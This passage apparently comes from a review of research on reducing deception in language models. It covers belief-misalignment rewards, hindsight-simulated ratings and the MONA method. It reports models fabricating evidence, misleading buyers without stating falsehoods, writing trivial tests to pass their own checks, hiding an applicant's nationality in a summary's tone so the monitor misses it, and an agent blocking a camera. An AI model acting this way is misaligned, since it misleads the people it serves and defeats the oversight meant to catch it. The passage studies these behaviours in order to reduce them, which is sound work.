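Some of the prosecutors' fabrications seemed to come from confusion, so Wei and colleagues also tried to make the models better at recognising fabrications. While a prosecutor trained on the belief reward, it also practised judging whether statements about a case were true. Some were real items of evidence and others were fabrications. The fabrications averaged about 10 words and the real items about 33, so a model could have told them apart by length. To prevent this, the researchers added real items with one detail changed and accurate paraphrases of other items.

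The models became almost perfect at this detection task, but they used about as many misaligned strategies as models that hadn't practised it. The penalty reduced misaligned strategies without clearly improving detection. Recognising a fabrication and avoiding one seem to be largely separate skills, and the belief reward gives a model no reason to avoid the fabrications it can recognise.

This is better evidence that models mislead knowingly than the recognition tests described earlier, which contained only false claims. Here a model couldn't score well by giving the same answer every time, so if it kept fabricating, confusion about the evidence is a less likely explanation. But answers to direct questions are still indirect evidence that a model misleads knowingly, and we can't tell from the count of misaligned strategies whether the models invented fewer claims.

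### Rewarding accurate beliefs

Any list of prohibited strategies will miss some ways of misleading people. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, look instead at what the listener ends up believing. Wei and colleagues took their house-selling and nutrition tasks from this study. In the house task, the truth is a list of five features, such as a garage and a quiet neighbourhood, which the house may or may not have. A language model estimates what the buyer believes about each one, and the measure is

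belief misalignment = (distance from the truth at the end − distance at the start) ÷ number of the seller's messages

In one example, a buyer assumes a house has all five features when it has only three. After three honest messages, the buyer is right about everything. Mistakes have fallen from two to zero, so the score is −2 ÷ 3, or about −0.67. A positive score would mean the buyer had become less accurate.

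This measure can detect deception by a seller who never says anything false. In another example, a shopper who wants a touchscreen hears about a laptop's "vibrant, responsive panel". By the end, the shopper wrongly believes that the laptop has a touchscreen, is light and has a long battery life. A judge that checked each message for deception found none. When 20 people rated 60 conversations for deceptiveness, their ratings correlated with belief misalignment at 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for four other measures.

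Abdulhai and colleagues report that models deceived their listeners in about 26% of messages even when their instructions seemed harmless, and they give an average rate of 43% for models trained with RLHF. These figures appear to use different measures, so they don't show that RLHF nearly doubles deception. Averaged over four tasks, the six instruction-tuned models score 0.41 on belief misalignment and the two models without such tuning score 0.43.

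Instruction tuning raised Llama-3.1-70B's score from 0.20 to 0.67 when it sold houses but lowered it from 0.52 to 0.33 when it gave nutrition advice. The 8-billion-parameter version's scores moved in the same directions. This fits the idea that models mislead more where it helps them succeed, although tuning may also have made them better at selling overall.

Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the house task to reduce deception. They included belief misalignment in the reward for each complete conversation. The table shows the results on held-out conversations.

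| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, rewarded only for the task | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, rewarded for the task and accurate beliefs | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, rewarded for accurate beliefs | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The headline result is a 77.6% reduction, from 0.49 to 0.11, but it compares the PPO model with the instruction-tuned version, not with the model PPO training started from. Measured from that starting model, the reduction is still large, at about 74%.

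Task reward fell from 0.52 to 0.40, but the model trained with KTO purely to do the task well also scored 0.40, so the drop may have come from something about the reinforcement learning itself rather than from honesty. Imitating filtered conversations reduced misalignment by about 40% and left the task reward unchanged, which makes it the better of the two methods if the seller's success matters. The Old Bailey results suggest that later training on sales alone might undo its benefit.

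The scores are hard to interpret because Abdulhai and colleagues rescale them to run from 0 to 1. They say that raw scores in the house task generally range from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling stretches this range evenly, a conversation that leaves the buyer no better or worse informed scores about 0.67. The untrained model's score of 0.42 would then mean that buyers usually ended up better informed than they began. The training would have made a fairly informative seller more informative, which is useful but different from making a deceptive seller honest.

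Some other prompts also produced odd results. Telling Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to lie about the house reduced its score from 0.68 to 0.47, while telling it to be honest raised it to 0.75. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training may override an instruction to lie, and that an instruction to be truthful may backfire. The measure might also reflect something other than dishonesty, such as how clearly the seller explains the features. Among the eight models, an instruction to be honest clearly reduced the score only for GPT-4o-mini and Gemma. In the conspiracy experiments with people, however, an instruction to be accurate greatly reduced GPT-4o's false claims.

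If the formula is used as a reward, a model could also reduce its penalty by talking for longer, because the formula divides by the number of messages. A seller who creates two false beliefs has a raw score of 0.5 if the conversation takes four messages, but only 0.2 if it takes ten. Using a total for the whole conversation would avoid this. With either version, the developer needs a complete list of the relevant facts during training, just as they need an answer key for calibration rewards.

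### Rating advice after its consequences

*Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation* (*RLHS*; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changes when a rater gives feedback. It draws on the idea that experience can reveal what a buyer wasn't told, as living in a house reveals a damp cellar. The setting is a simulated shop like the one these researchers used to study indifference to truth.

Under ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the assistant at the end of the conversation. That rating depends on how well the customer expects the purchase to turn out, and the assistant can raise this expectation by lying. In RLHS, the customer first decides what to buy, then a model simulates what happens next, and the customer rates the assistant after that. For example, the customer might discover in the simulation that a television doesn't have the 8K resolution they needed. This lowers the rate at which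 false claims earn approval, which is *b* in the earlier arithmetic.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's mistakes give the assistant no incentive to mislead as long as they don't depend on what the assistant said. This requires keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, since a persuasive lie might otherwise influence the simulated outcome too.

They trained Llama-2-7B with PPO, using a larger Llama model to play the customers and simulate the outcomes. A purchase was worth −1 to the customer if it lacked the required feature and up to 1 if it was suitable, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product. Buying nothing was worth 0.

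| When the customer gave the rating | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Value to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate ratings, at least 71% of customers must have bought something that didn't meet their needs, because no other result has a negative value. Customers were still almost perfectly satisfied. Hindsight ratings made the average value positive, even when the simulator was the same small model as the assistant.

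Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. This time they trained them with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Each participant had to find a product with a certain feature and could ask the assistant about features and prices before deciding whether to buy.

| Result with human participants | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
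|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people were about as satisfied with the honest assistant as with the misleading one. The large fall in satisfaction among simulated customers may therefore exaggerate how much honesty displeases real ones. This is some of the best evidence for any of these training changes because it measures what happened to people's choices, but it covers only ten shopping scenarios, and the assistant's answers came from a prepared set.

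Rewarding a model for pleasing shoppers can also reduce its accuracy on unrelated questions, and training with hindsight seems to prevent this. On one test of recognising made-up answers, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate ratings but was 58% after training with hindsight.

Hindsight works only if the consequences reveal the lie. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so an assistant that wrongly told them a suitable product was unsuitable would not have been corrected. Some consequences also take years to appear or have many causes. A patient who follows bad nutrition advice may never know why they feel tired. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need more complex simulations.

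### Rewarding one step at a time

Including outcomes in the reward can create a different problem when a model takes several steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep them out. They work at Google DeepMind, and their method's full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each step to maximise

reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

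MONA replaces the second term with a forecast:

reward for this step + an overseer's approval of this step

The overseer estimates how useful the step will be without seeing what it leads to. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

Suppose a model selling the damp house mentions in its second message that a certain surveyor is the most trusted in town, then falsely claims in its fourth that this surveyor passed the cellar. If the buyer agrees to a viewing, ordinary training reinforces both messages. Under MONA, the second message's reward depends only on how the overseer judged it at the time, so the lie's later success can't reinforce the message that prepared for it.

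Farquhar and colleagues call this a multi-step reward hack, meaning that it required at least two steps. They tested MONA in three settings. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

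The setting closest to persuasion is a loan application task. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A model could therefore get more reward by conveying nationality in the rewritten text in a way the monitor didn't detect.

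The model did this by changing its tone. A Welsh applicant had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, which the model described as a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it described the same figures as a worrying lack of disposable income. The monitor found almost nothing to penalise. But when the researchers swapped nationalities while keeping everything else the same, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, which shows that its decisions depended on the hidden information. The MONA model's performance didn't change, and it did about as well as possible without access to nationality.

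The slanted summary resembles paltering, except that the same model read it at the next step. Training on the final decision taught the model both what to emphasise and how to interpret that emphasis. MONA removed the incentive to coordinate the two steps without anyone having to detect the signal in the summary.

In the third setting, a simple agent pushed boxes into a hole in view of a camera. It was supposed to push in only one box, but it could get more reward by blocking the camera and pushing in two. The agent behaved as intended when it looked only one step ahead and had good forecasts from the overseer. Looking further ahead made it more likely to block the camera. With less accurate forecasts, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, so developers may have to accept some risk of reward hacking to get a capable agent.

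An agent trained with MONA misses good plans whose value the overseer can't see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in a 2016 game of Go between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought the move was a mistake until it helped AlphaGo win, so an overseer would probably have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, both because of this limitation and because developers could still detect most reward hacking.

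It also doesn't solve reward hacking within a single step, and many misleading strategies need only one. A forged confession can persuade a juror without any preparation, and a flattering reply can earn a thumbs-up immediately. A message counts as one step however much private reasoning comes before it, so the model still has an incentive to make the message sound good if the overseer can't check it. An overseer with the seller's file could reject the invented surveyor, but one who knows only what the buyer knows could not.

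### Which outcomes to trust

Farquhar and colleagues discuss RLHS directly and think that forecasts are safer than hindsight for highly capable models. In support, they ran another version of the loan experiment. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and used the result of its decision as the approval, instead of asking an overseer. The model being trained soon learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone again, because the fixed copy responded to that tone. Looking only one step ahead didn't prevent this once the approval depended on an outcome.

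The two studies disagree less than this suggests because their outcomes differ. Nothing a shop assistant says can change whether a television has 8K resolution, so the outcome exposes a lie. In the loan experiment, the outcome rewarded what the rules prohibited. Selling a house involves both kinds of outcome. A false remark about the cellar will earn a higher reward if the reward depends on whether the buyer signs the contract, but probably a lower one if it depends on what the buyer thinks after a wet winter in the house.
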